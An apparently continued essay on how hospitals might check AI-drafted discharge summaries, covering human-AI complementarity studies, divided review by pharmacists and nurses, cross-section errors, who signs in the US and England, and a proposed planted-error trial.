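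In several experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone. Members of the public scored 75.8% on photographs of moles with help from an AI that was right on 83.3% of them. The dermatology physicians scored 82.6% with AI, while the paper's figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of four sets of biology questions, but the AI alone often outperformed the novices it was helping.

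Less expert reviewers can do better than the AI they use, as the junior pharmacists in Shanghai did, but those pharmacists knew enough about prescriptions to dismiss many of its false alarms. Anyone who proposes that less expert staff use AI to review specialist claims should have to show that the staff judge those claims more accurately than the AI does alone.

A reviewer can lower the overall score and still be useful, because the score weights every error equally. A hospital might accept several false alarms for each dangerous error that the reviewer catches and the AI misses. The hospital should count false alarms and missed errors separately, both for the AI alone and for the AI with a reviewer.

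### Disagreeing at the right time

A reviewer who knows less than the AI can still improve on it by disagreeing selectively. In the example, the reviewer judged 20 of the 100 claims alone. If those 20 were chosen at random, they would include two of the AI's ten errors on average. The table shows the results when the reviewer has some sense of when the AI is wrong, and so picks more of its errors.

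| AI errors among the 20 claims | AI right on the other 80 | Reviewer right on the 20 | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no selection) | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| 5 | 75 | 12 | 87 |
| 8 | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| 8, with better evidence for the 20 | 78 | 18 | 96 |

A reviewer who is right only 60% of the time will get about eight of 20 doubtful claims wrong, and therefore has to catch eight of the AI's ten errors among them just to match the AI's score. Checking helps much more if the reviewer can settle the doubtful claims reliably, for instance by finding the original report or asking the specialist.

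People can choose which claims to check based on their own doubts or on the AI's confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the second method at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the combined votes of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was correct only 60.5% of the time, while the people's combined votes were correct 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

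This is one of the few experiments in which less accurate people improved on a more accurate AI. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result. The method also combined votes from about five or six people per sentence. With the AI's evidence, individuals judged 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, while the combined votes were correct on 84.5%, so a hospital with one clerk per claim should expect a smaller gain.

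Using the AI's confidence to decide which questions to send to people worked less well on a wider range of tasks. In the experiments of Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. Sending exactly those to people would have raised accuracy by about nine points. The best method tested raised it by 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, and people with relevant training might have added more.

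A hospital would have to test whether its AI's confidence predicts accuracy on specialist claims before using that confidence to decide who checks each claim. It could have the AI judge a few hundred claims that specialists have already judged, and see whether its low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often than the others.

### From medical questions to summary claims

In most of these experiments, people had to answer a question. A reviewer of a summary usually has the narrower task of deciding whether a claim agrees with the specialist's note. The difficulty depends on the wording.

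Suppose an oncologist's letter records "neoadjuvant chemotherapy" and the draft has "chemotherapy after surgery". A clerk who knows no oncology can still catch this mistake. An AI can explain that "neoadjuvant" means before the main treatment, which here is surgery, and the clerk can confirm the definition in a medical dictionary.

A cardiology claim about the heart failure patient could be harder to check. Suppose the cardiologist wrote that the decision about an implanted defibrillator should wait for another echocardiogram after three months of medicines, and the draft says "defibrillator not needed". The draft presents a postponed decision as a decision against the device, and it loses the reason for the repeat scan. A reviewer without medical training could notice this by reading the two sentences closely, but might defer to an AI that confidently explains that they are equivalent because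 the patient isn't getting a defibrillator now.

Deciding whether three months is the right time to wait takes a cardiologist, or at least a physician who knows the guidelines and the patient. A reviewer can't settle it by comparing the summary with the note. AI help may let the reviewer ask a better question, but the experiments give no reason to let the reviewer make that decision.

The task in Jain and colleagues' study is the closest to checking claims because people compared a sentence with sources. The study showed ten groups different amounts of the AI's work. On the low-confidence sentences, only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about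 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people shown both did significantly worse than unaided people. This supports giving less expert reviewers links and quotations but withholding the verdict.

The best kind of help may change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round, the same pool of people had improved their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A hospital that tests its software on new reviewers should repeat the test after they have had some practice.

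Reviewers of summaries may well do better than the people in these experiments. The record often contains the answer, whereas an online search about surgery may not. Nurses and pharmacists also know far more medicine than the general public, even outside their own field, and they can ask a colleague.

Other differences make clinical summaries harder to check. A model writes its draft from the record, so even a false claim tends to resemble a real passage, and the reviewer may find something that appears to support it. Hospital notes can also contradict each other. Errors are less common in a good draft than in experiments where the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so reviewers may stop expecting them. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, freelancers had access to sources but still grew more confident in wrong answers while doing research.

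GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment are also far weaker than current models. A current model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so a reviewer would have to be more accurate to improve on its answers. Its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot. A hospital therefore can't use this evidence to predict how accurate its reviewers will be on specialist claims, or even whether they will do better or worse than the participants did.

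### Judge first, then see the AI's view

Like pharmacists, reviewers of specialist claims should commit to a judgment before they see the AI's verdict. The skin study gives this advice only weak support. Final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after making their own decision. More people were deferential to the AI when they saw its prediction first, but the difference among the public could have been due to chance. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who saw written explanations. That is only about four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight versions of the experiment. The abstract of the published version, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, reports only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may" influence people more strongly.

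For people who know nothing about the subject, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's isn't enough. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did this, and most still followed the AI. Because a guess is easy to give up, a reviewer checking a specialist claim should first gather evidence, for example by finding the passage in the cardiologist's note and copying the words that confirm or contradict the claim. The reviewer can then compare the AI's verdict with that quotation.

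If the reviewer and the AI disagree, the software should keep both answers and send the claim to someone who can settle it. Asking the reviewer to reconsider would mostly test how persuasive the AI is.

### Show both sides

An AI can present the best case that a claim is right and the best case that it is wrong. For the defibrillator claim, the case for it might be that the patient is going home without one, and the case against it that the cardiologist planned to decide after another scan. A reviewer who sees both can check the note for that specific conflict.

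In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who read arguments for both answers before the chat scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not. The planned analysis showed no clear overall benefit, but in an unplanned analysis, the arguments improved accuracy when the model's direct answer was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. People who saw only the model's side scored significantly below the model alone, while those who saw both sides did not.

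*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read AI debaters argue for different answers. The comparison is with their own earlier beliefs, so it doesn't show that they did better than an AI answering alone. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, however, opposing arguments made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored them.

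Showing people two answers can still steer them toward one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. But it rose 17.4 points when the AI's preferred answer was right and only 5.3 points, which could have been chance, when that answer was wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The software should therefore vary the order and not mark which answer the AI prefers.

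Writing a case against every claim would waste time and cast doubt on many correct statements. It makes more sense when the summary's wording differs from the specialist's or when two notes conflict.

### Allow "cannot tell"

A reviewer who has to choose between "supported" and "not supported" will sometimes guess, probably in the AI's favor. "Cannot tell" should be a normal answer that sends the claim to a physician or the specialist, along with the passage the reviewer found and what remains unclear.

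The earlier arithmetic shows why this could help. If the reviewer refers the 20 claims to a physician who is right about 95% of them, instead of judging them alone, the total correct rises from 84 to 91 out of 100, just above the AI's 90, even if the 20 are a random selection. If they include eight of the AI's ten errors, the total rises to 97. The reviewer only has to recognize which claims someone else should check, without knowing the right answers.

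Jain and colleagues let people answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and scored it as wrong, so the experiments show little about how well people would use this option. Scoring it that way makes sense in a test of accuracy but would teach a hospital reviewer to guess. A hospital should instead record how often referred claims turn out to be wrong and how many errors remain among the claims that reviewers approved.

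Reviewers could also refer too many claims. If a clerk answers "cannot tell" to every cardiology claim, the physician has to check them all and the clerk has only added a delay. The hospital should then send those claims straight to the physician and have the clerk compare details such as names, dates and measurements. A reviewer who never answers "cannot tell" on unfamiliar content is more dangerous, because this looks efficient.

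## Combining the checks and signing the summary

All the reviewers can do their parts correctly and still leave the summary unsafe. Suppose the hospital divides the invented heart failure patient's summary by section and gives the medicines to a pharmacist and the follow-up plan to a nurse. The pharmacist confirms that the ward stopped spironolactone on day 3 and plans to restart it after a potassium test. The nurse confirms that the patient has a heart failure clinic visit on March 14. But nobody has ordered the potassium test. The pharmacist assumes the test belongs to the follow-up plan, but the plan doesn't include it, so the nurse has nothing to check.

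The patient then arrives at the clinic without a result. If the cardiologist notices, the patient waits longer for a drug she needs. If not, she may restart the drug while her potassium is still dangerously high.

### Errors that no single section shows

A cross-section error is one that a reader can find only by reading two parts of a summary together. Some are contradictions, like the earlier example of warfarin blood tests for a patient no longer taking warfarin. Others are gaps, like the missing potassium test, where one section depends on something that another section should arrange but doesn't. Gaps are harder to notice because no two sentences disagree.

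The AI help described earlier would probably miss this gap too. Every claim about the patient's spironolactone has a source, so a checking model would label each one "supported". A list of key facts might include "potassium test before restarting spironolactone", but the medication section mentions the test, so a reviewer would mark it present.

### How many errors the combined checks catch

Divided review may catch more or fewer errors than one physician would, depending partly on how common cross-section errors are. The table uses invented figures for two sets of 100 errors. In both sets, the narrow reviewers find 80% of the errors in medicines, 60% of those in nursing content, 30% of those in the medical narrative and none of the cross-section errors.

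| Kind of error | Errors in set A | Caught | Errors in set B | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 45 | 36 | 35 | 28 |
| Nursing content | 25 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Medical narrative | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Cross-section | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 100 | 46 |

A single physician who finds half of the errors of each kind catches 50 in either set. Divided review therefore catches more errors than the physician in set A and fewer in set B, although its reviewers are equally good in both. If the other errors keep their proportions from set A, divided review catches fewer than the physician once cross-section errors exceed about 21% of the total.

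The 30% figure for the narrative assumes that a less expert reviewer checks it. If the physician checks the narrative instead and finds half of its errors, the team catches 61 errors in set A and 50 in set B, which is enough to tie.

Counting all errors equally may make divided review look better than it is. In set A, the physician working alone finds five cross-section errors that the team misses. If each of these did more than 2.4 times as much harm as an error of another kind, the lone physician would prevent more harm than the team despite finding fewer errors.

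The studies of AI drafts described earlier can't provide the real figures because they sorted errors into omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. The missing potassium test would have counted as an omission like any other.

### An owner for each dependency

A dependency is a statement in the summary that is safe only if something else happens. Words such as "after", "until", "if" and "pending" often mark one. The simplest rule is that whoever checks the statement also checks what it depends on. A pharmacist who confirms "restart after a potassium test" must also find out whether someone has ordered the test, when it will happen, and who will act on the result.

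Doctors in the UK already have a similar duty when they delegate. *Delegation and referral*, guidance from their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), requires clear instructions about what needs to be done, by whom and by when. At least four dependencies in the heart failure patient's summary need the same detail.

| Statement | What it depends on | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone is to restart after a potassium test | A test before March 14 and someone to act on the result | Pharmacist |
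| Her daughter will weigh her every morning | A weight gain at which to call, and a number to call | Nurse |
| The diuretic caused the kidney injury | A repeat creatinine test while she takes furosemide at home | Physician |
| The defibrillator decision waits for another echocardiogram | A scan in three months | Ward clerk |

The owner of a problem doesn't need the authority to fix it. A pharmacist who can't order blood tests can ask the physician to order one, then check that the order was placed. The corrected plan might read "Potassium test on March 11; the heart failure clinic will use the result on March 14 to decide about spironolactone."

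A model could list every statement that contains a condition, but reviewers would have to add those that only imply one. For example, "The diuretic caused the kidney injury" contains no "if" or "until", and only someone who knows what furosemide does to the kidneys would see that the patient needs another blood test.

### A short reading of the whole text

Owners can follow up only the dependencies that somebody has noticed, so one person should also read the whole summary. The final signer is the natural choice, since they have to take responsibility for the text anyway. They should read it after the narrow reviewers have made their corrections, because a correction in one section can conflict with another section.

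The signer checks whether the parts of the summary fit together. Every problem in the narrative should have a plan, the medicines should make sense for the diagnoses, and the events should be possible in the order given. The signer doesn't need to recheck every dose and date.

If this reading finds 40% of the cross-section errors and 10% of the other errors that the narrow reviewers missed, the total rises from 57 to about 64 in set A and from 46 to about 59 in set B. Even a fairly poor reading would help. In set B, the team would match the lone physician if the reading caught only four of the 25 cross-section errors.

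The hospital shouldn't count on AI drafting to free the time for this. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes the ten-week Stanford pilot, in which 11 attending physicians used the drafting agent. Their burnout fell, but the time they saved was modest compared with the effort they felt they had saved, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). The time would have to come mainly from the checks the physician no longer does.

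### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals have long experience with second readers, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something the second nurse is supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently checked 36 of these (1%) and did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The rates are high because any departure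 from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, other than in timing, counted as an error. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

Double-checks that nurses chose to do had better results. Among the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require one, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without. Nearly all of these checks were primed as well, so priming doesn't necessarily make a check useless. Perhaps nurses asked for a second opinion when they had a particular doubt. They were also less likely to be multitasking when they double-checked, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers saw too few independent checks to tell whether independence helps.

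Other evidence is limited. In a simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check noticed the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to check singly. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. In a reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are lacking but defends independent checks when hospitals use them judiciously.

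Using double checks judiciously probably means using them less often. In the Italian survey *Medical error in neonatal units*, double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors better than double-checking every drug. A survey can't establish the cause, but staff may well take a check more seriously when it is unusual. For a summary, this favors having a second person recheck only the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong, such as the plan to restart spironolactone.

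A second reader who misses the same errors as the first adds little, so independence should matter for human reviewers as it does for the models that draft and check summaries. Readers from different professions may miss different errors. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy.

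A final signer who opens a summary covered in green ticks is primed by the earlier checks. The signer should read the plain text first, note any doubts, and only then open the record of who checked what. The hospital can't confirm from signatures alone that this happened. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, warns that a documented double-check was not necessarily an independent one.

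### Residents editing AI drafts at NYU Langone

A physician who reads an AI draft from beginning to end may still not check it carefully. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York. Each stay had two summaries of the hospital course, one written by clinicians at the time and one generated by a tool in the record system that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited both versions under the tight time limits described earlier, without knowing which one the tool had generated.

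The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, measured in characters. Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing the source. They made 200 comparisons, two for each stay.

| Which edited version had fewer invented or mistaken statements? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| The physicians' version | 52 (26.0%) |
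| The AI version | 19 (9.5%) |

The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favored the physicians' version. The attending physicians also found the AI version more complete and rated the two versions about equal overall.

The residents may have left more errors in the AI text because it read well and they trusted it too easily, a tendency called automation bias. But the AI drafts may also have had more errors to begin with, in which case the residents could have removed the same share and still left more behind. The attending physicians saw only the edited versions, so the pilot can't distinguish between these explanations. The residents might also have caught more errors without the three-minute limit.

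The attending physicians attributed many of the mistakes to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The tool's models couldn't read a whole stay at once, so it summarized each note and then summarized the summaries, which often confused the chronology. Newer models don't need this workaround. Even so, a hurried reading of the whole text missed some of these sequencing errors, so the signer should probably have a specific instruction to follow the dates through the narrative.

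As in Taipei, the amount of editing doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the drafts. NYU Langone has since made the tool link each fact to its source note. The hospital also planned a randomized trial of note quality and writing time, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Physicians approving work prepared by others

A Google experiment comes closer to the final signer's job, because experienced physicians had to approve notes and plans they had not written. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It writes a note with a likely diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician then reads the note alongside the full conversation,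 edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went through the process three times, prepared once by g-AMIE, once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once by an early-career primary care physician. The overseeing physicians, who typically had 12 years' experience, didn't know who had prepared each case. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Other physicians then rated the results, and an AI scored whether the leading diagnosis was correct.

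| | Prepared by AI | Prepared by nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Prepared by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Note, edits and decision rated good overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The physicians' approval was not strong evidence that a case was satisfactory. They approved 93.3% of the AI's messages, but the raters considered their decisions appropriate in only half of the AI's cases and a smaller share of the others. The raters' most common complaint was that the overseeing physician hadn't edited the notes appropriately.

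The physicians' edits also rarely improved the AI's diagnoses, making them better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. But the researchers found that the physicians consistently corrected invented details. A physician with the conversation on the screen can see that the patient never mentioned a symptom, whereas improving a diagnosis takes better judgment than the AI's.

However, the raters may not always have been right. They may have disagreed with the overseeing physicians about medicine or about what a note is for, since some physicians edited with billing or the patient's understanding in mind. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn against reading the results as a ranking of AI and clinicians, because the workflow suited the AI and the clinicians had no training in it. In a hospital, the signer has usually met the patient and so knows things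 the overseeing physicians did not.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier experiment. Physicians described the reviewing as mentally demanding, and the AI's cases took them slightly longer than the others, probably because the AI wrote longer notes. A hospital that wants physicians to read the whole summary carefully should therefore keep it short.

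### Rules for escalation

The overseeing physicians told Vedadi and colleagues that besides approving the message or requesting a consultation, they wanted to be able to contact the patient directly or arrange more urgent care. Reviewers of a summary also need an option between approval and rejection, and they need to know in advance where to send each kind of problem.

| Problem | Who deals with it | What happens meanwhile |
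|---|---|---|
| A reviewer answers "cannot tell" | The author of the source note, or the physician | The claim stays marked as unchecked |
| Two reviewers disagree | The final signer, who sees both answers and their sources | Neither answer replaces the other |
| A dependency has no owner or no date | The final signer | A high-risk item blocks the signature |
| Someone edits a claim after the check | The reviewer who checked it | The software removes the earlier approval |
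| Nobody can answer before the patient leaves | The final signer | The summary says what is unknown and who will find out |

The software should remove approval after an edit because a small change can invalidate an earlier check. If the physician moves the clinic visit from March 14 to March 7, the date still matches the appointment system, but the potassium test on March 11 is too late for the visit. The software should send the change to the pharmacist as well as to the person who checked the appointment.

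Some health systems already use AI with several levels of human help. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, most of whom have only a few weeks' training. When the chatbot can't answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on an answer.

Only a few kinds of problem should prevent signing, such as a high-risk drug without its monitoring test, or a pending result that nobody has agreed to follow up. If every open question blocked the signature, patients would wait in hospital for trivial corrections and staff would learn to click past the warnings. The patient's missing potassium test should prevent signing, but a missing detail about her diet should not.

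### Who may sign in the US and in England

In the US, the clause on discharge summaries in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lists what the summary must contain but doesn't specify who must sign it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the conditions for hospitals treating Medicare patients. Under the section of its inspectors' manual headed *A-0467* (2013), the practitioner who admitted the patient is responsible for the stay, including the discharge summary. That practitioner is usually a physician, but can be another qualified practitioner with admitting privileges if state law and hospital policy allow it.

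A covering physician who knows the patient may write the summary at the responsible physician's request. The responsible physician may also delegate the writing to other staff, such as nurse practitioners, within the limits of state law. The writer signs, dates and times the entry, and the responsible physician also signs it "to verify its content". CMS updated its hospital manual in March 2026, but *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) doesn't list the passage on these rules among the changes.

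Hospitals add their own rules. The University of Toledo requires an attending physician to countersign all residents' notes, except in some primary care, but doesn't require a countersignature for notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants working within their scope of practice. A hospital that doesn't require that countersignature should still expect inspectors to look for the physician's signature on a delegated discharge summary.

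England's national standard requires less. *Transfer of Care*, from the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), divides the discharge summary into 22 sections, six of them mandatory. One of the six identifies the "person completing record", but no section is for a supervising doctor's signature. In PRSB's model summary, *Hospital discharge combined scenario and example discharge*, this person is a doctor in the first year after medical school. The NHS Standard Contract requires use of the standard, according to PRSB's *Transfers of care*, and NHS England took charge of the standard in January 2026. It defines what a summary contains but not who is authorised to complete one, so a hospital may well have stricter rules.

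In England, too, AI drafts still need a responsible person. Healthcare Management's *AI to cut paperwork to free up doctors' time for patients* reports that a medical expert responsible for the patient must fully review each draft from the NHS's discharge tool. In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, critics say they have been assured that human sign-off will be the final step, but they still worry about how fast the NHS is introducing the tool.

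### What the signature covers

Delegating checks reduces the signer's work more than the signer's responsibility. Under the CMS guidance, the responsible physician's signature on a delegated summary verifies its content, with no exception for sections that a pharmacist or nurse has checked. The guidance doesn't specify how the physician should verify the content, so it is unclear how far the physician may rely on a colleague's check. CMS is more explicit about orders. *A 0454*, another part of the manual, states that a practitioner who signs another's order takes responsibility for it as complete, accurate and final.

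Under the GMC's professional standards, a doctor who delegates properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do, but remains accountable for the decision to delegate, for the instructions and for steps to keep the patient safe. The doctor in charge of the patient also remains accountable for the patient's overall management. If a suitably trained pharmacist with clear instructions overlooks a wrong dose, the GMC would not hold the doctor accountable for that mistake. If the doctor never made clear who should arrange the potassium test, the fault lies at least partly in the delegation. A court deciding on compensation might divide the blame differently.

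The hospital should record each check so that the signer can see what it covered. For each claim or dependency, the record should list the reviewer, the source, the time and any open questions. The pharmacist signs for the medicines, the nurse for the bedside content, and the physician for the whole summary. The physician's statement should be true as well as reassuring, so it should say "I have read the whole summary and resolved the open questions" rather than "I have verified every statement", which would usually be untrue. Small and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether such statements make the documents more accurate.

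For the heart failure patient, the record would have a line for the potassium test, with spaces for the date, the person receiving the result and the person deciding about spironolactone. If those spaces are empty when the physician comes to sign, the physician can still order the test before the patient goes home.

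## Testing whether divided review works

No published trial appears to have split the checking of AI-written summaries by role and compared the result with one physician's check. A hospital could run such a trial. It would need real summaries with planted errors, a few dozen reviewers for each method, and one written definition of an error.

### What the existing trials compare

The nearest trials compare ways of writing summaries, not ways of checking them. A registered trial, *the accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*, randomizes discharges from several departments of a university hospital. For half, a model drafts the hospital course and physicians may edit it. Physicians write the other half themselves. The main outcome is whether the summary has all the important information and nothing false. Only physicians check the drafts, so the trial can't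 show whether a pharmacist or nurse would catch more errors.

The pediatric emergency trial described earlier has the same limit, but its method is useful. The researchers compared the model's drafts with the records the doctors signed, so they could tell that most of the wrong abbreviations had not been corrected.

*Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) describes nurses' review of 117 AI summaries written from surgeons' notes on children's operations. The nurses found that AI could make the notes clearer, but they had doubts about accuracy and timeliness. Their opinions don't show what share of the errors they would catch.

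### Why physicians can't supply the answer key

To score reviewers, a hospital has to know which statements are wrong. It can't rely on a physician's list of errors, because physicians miss too many. The best precedent for a planted-error trial is Biro and colleagues' experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in that experiment caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

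Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 errors and a physician finds 30 of them. If those 30 become the answer key, a pharmacist who finds 20 others will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Adding physicians only partly solves this problem. Three physicians who each find 30% of the errors independently would together find about 66%, and fewer if they all overlook the same ones.

Physicians do better at some tasks. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which 12 radiologists found an average of 62% of the missing words in reports. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, which may be why people correct so many. These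 tasks differ too much to predict how a physician would do on discharge summaries, so the trial has to measure it.

### Planting errors in real summaries

A seeded error avoids the problem because the researchers put it in the summary and know what the text should say. They would start with AI drafts for the hospital's recent patients, have clinicians correct each draft against the record, and then make a second copy with an error added. The two copies would go to different reviewers.

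Clinicians' own summaries would be a poor substitute for corrected drafts. Yesil reports that in the London study, 51.5% of the clinicians' summaries had high harm scores for requested actions and plans after discharge, compared with 26.8% of the AI drafts.

The seeds should cover every kind of error the hospital wants its reviewers to catch. For the heart failure patient, they might look like this.

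| Kind of error | Corrected draft | Copy with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Furosemide 40 mg once a day | Furosemide 40 mg twice a day |
| Unsupported statement | No mention of a dietitian | A dietitian advised her about salt |
| Omission | Potassium reached 5.9 mmol/L | No mention of the high potassium |
| Plan written as done | Potassium test due on March 11 | Potassium rechecked before discharge |
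| Cross-section contradiction | Spironolactone stopped in both sections | Stopped in the medication list, continued in the follow-up plan |
| Cross-section gap | Test in both the medication section and the follow-up plan | Test missing from the follow-up plan |

Some of the planted omissions should be subtle. TechTarget reports that omissions in the Stanford drafts were typically a missing plan for a stable long-term condition, unstated uncertainty about a diagnosis, or too little emphasis on an important detail. If all the planted omissions are obvious, every group will perform better in the test than it would on the ward.

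Notes repeat facts, so the researchers should remove every mention of a fact from some copies and only the main mention from others, then report the two results separately.

Before the trial starts, clinicians also have to grade how serious each seed is. A written scale seems to help graders agree. In Fox and colleagues' study of omissions, two AI models that graded facts without a scale agreed barely more than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two models that used one reached 0.66. The pairs of models and the facts also differed, so the scale may not explain the whole improvement.

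Some errors remain hard to grade. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, judged 117 planted errors in answers to health questions. Two reviewers judged each error, and they agreed 69.2% of the time on whether it would change the diagnosis or treatment. Excluding four kinds of error, such as overconfidence and unnecessary extra diagnoses, raised agreement to 84%. A hospital can therefore grade a wrong dose fairly reliably, but should get more than two opinions on a sentence that only sounds too certain.

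Reviewers should know that some summaries contain errors, but not how many or which ones. Ten errors spread over 20 summaries, with none in some of them, would be reasonable. This is probably more than a good product makes, so reviewers may be more alert in the trial than in ordinary work. The seeded copies must stay out of the live record, where another clinician might act on them.

A trial on past stays can test how well reviewers compare the summary with the record, but it will underrate nurses and physicians because they won't have met the patient. A nurse can't remember how the patient walked, for example, and a physician lacks the final signer's main advantage, which is having treated her. The hospital should therefore run a second stage around the time of discharge, with clinicians reviewing test copies for patients they have just cared for.

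### Five ways of checking the same text

The trial needs five groups because a result for the whole team doesn't show which part of it was useful.

| Group | What it checks | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reviewer alone | The claims assigned to that role | How well the role does without AI |
| AI alone | The same claims | The AI-only baseline for that role |
| Narrow reviewer with AI | The same claims | Whether the two together beat either one |
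| One physician | The whole summary | How well current practice does |
| Full divided team | The whole summary, including the final reading | Whether the new arrangement does better |

Researchers should compare a pharmacist with the AI and with the physician on medication claims only. They should score the full team on every error in the summary, including those that don't fall within any single reviewer's section. Leaving those errors out would hide the team's most likely weakness.

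The lone physician should have the same AI help as the team. Otherwise the team might do better only because it had better software. The physician also has less time than several people together, so a hospital with the resources for a sixth group should add one in which a single physician gets as many minutes as the team uses in total. If that physician does as well as the team, the hospital needs more reviewing time rather than different reviewers.

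The same narrow reviewers can work both with and without AI. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* randomized which condition each pharmacist did first. This design needs fewer reviewers because it compares each person with themselves, but no reviewer should see the same summary twice. A physician who signs for a divided team also shouldn't review the same summaries alone.

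### What to count

The researchers should count an error as caught only if the final text is right. Bedi and colleagues used a looser measure in a small randomized study of their omission software. They counted an omission as covered if the software had flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Three clinicians reviewed some documents with the flags and others without, and all three covered more omissions by this measure when they had the flags. They also highlighted more omissions themselves, which is better evidence that the software helped. Nobody recorded whether the clinicians accepted each flag, and no clinician scored the summaries they produced.

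A reviewer may also notice a problem and fix it wrongly, so the answer key for each seeded error should state which corrections are acceptable. If a reviewer refers a claim to someone else, the error counts as caught only when that person resolves it. The researchers should report the share of seeded errors caught at each level of severity.

False alarms are harder to count, since a corrected draft may still contain an error that nobody knew about. When a reviewer flags a passage without a seeded error, someone has to judge whether the flag is right. Real errors found this way are valuable, but the researchers should report them separately because nobody knows how many there were.

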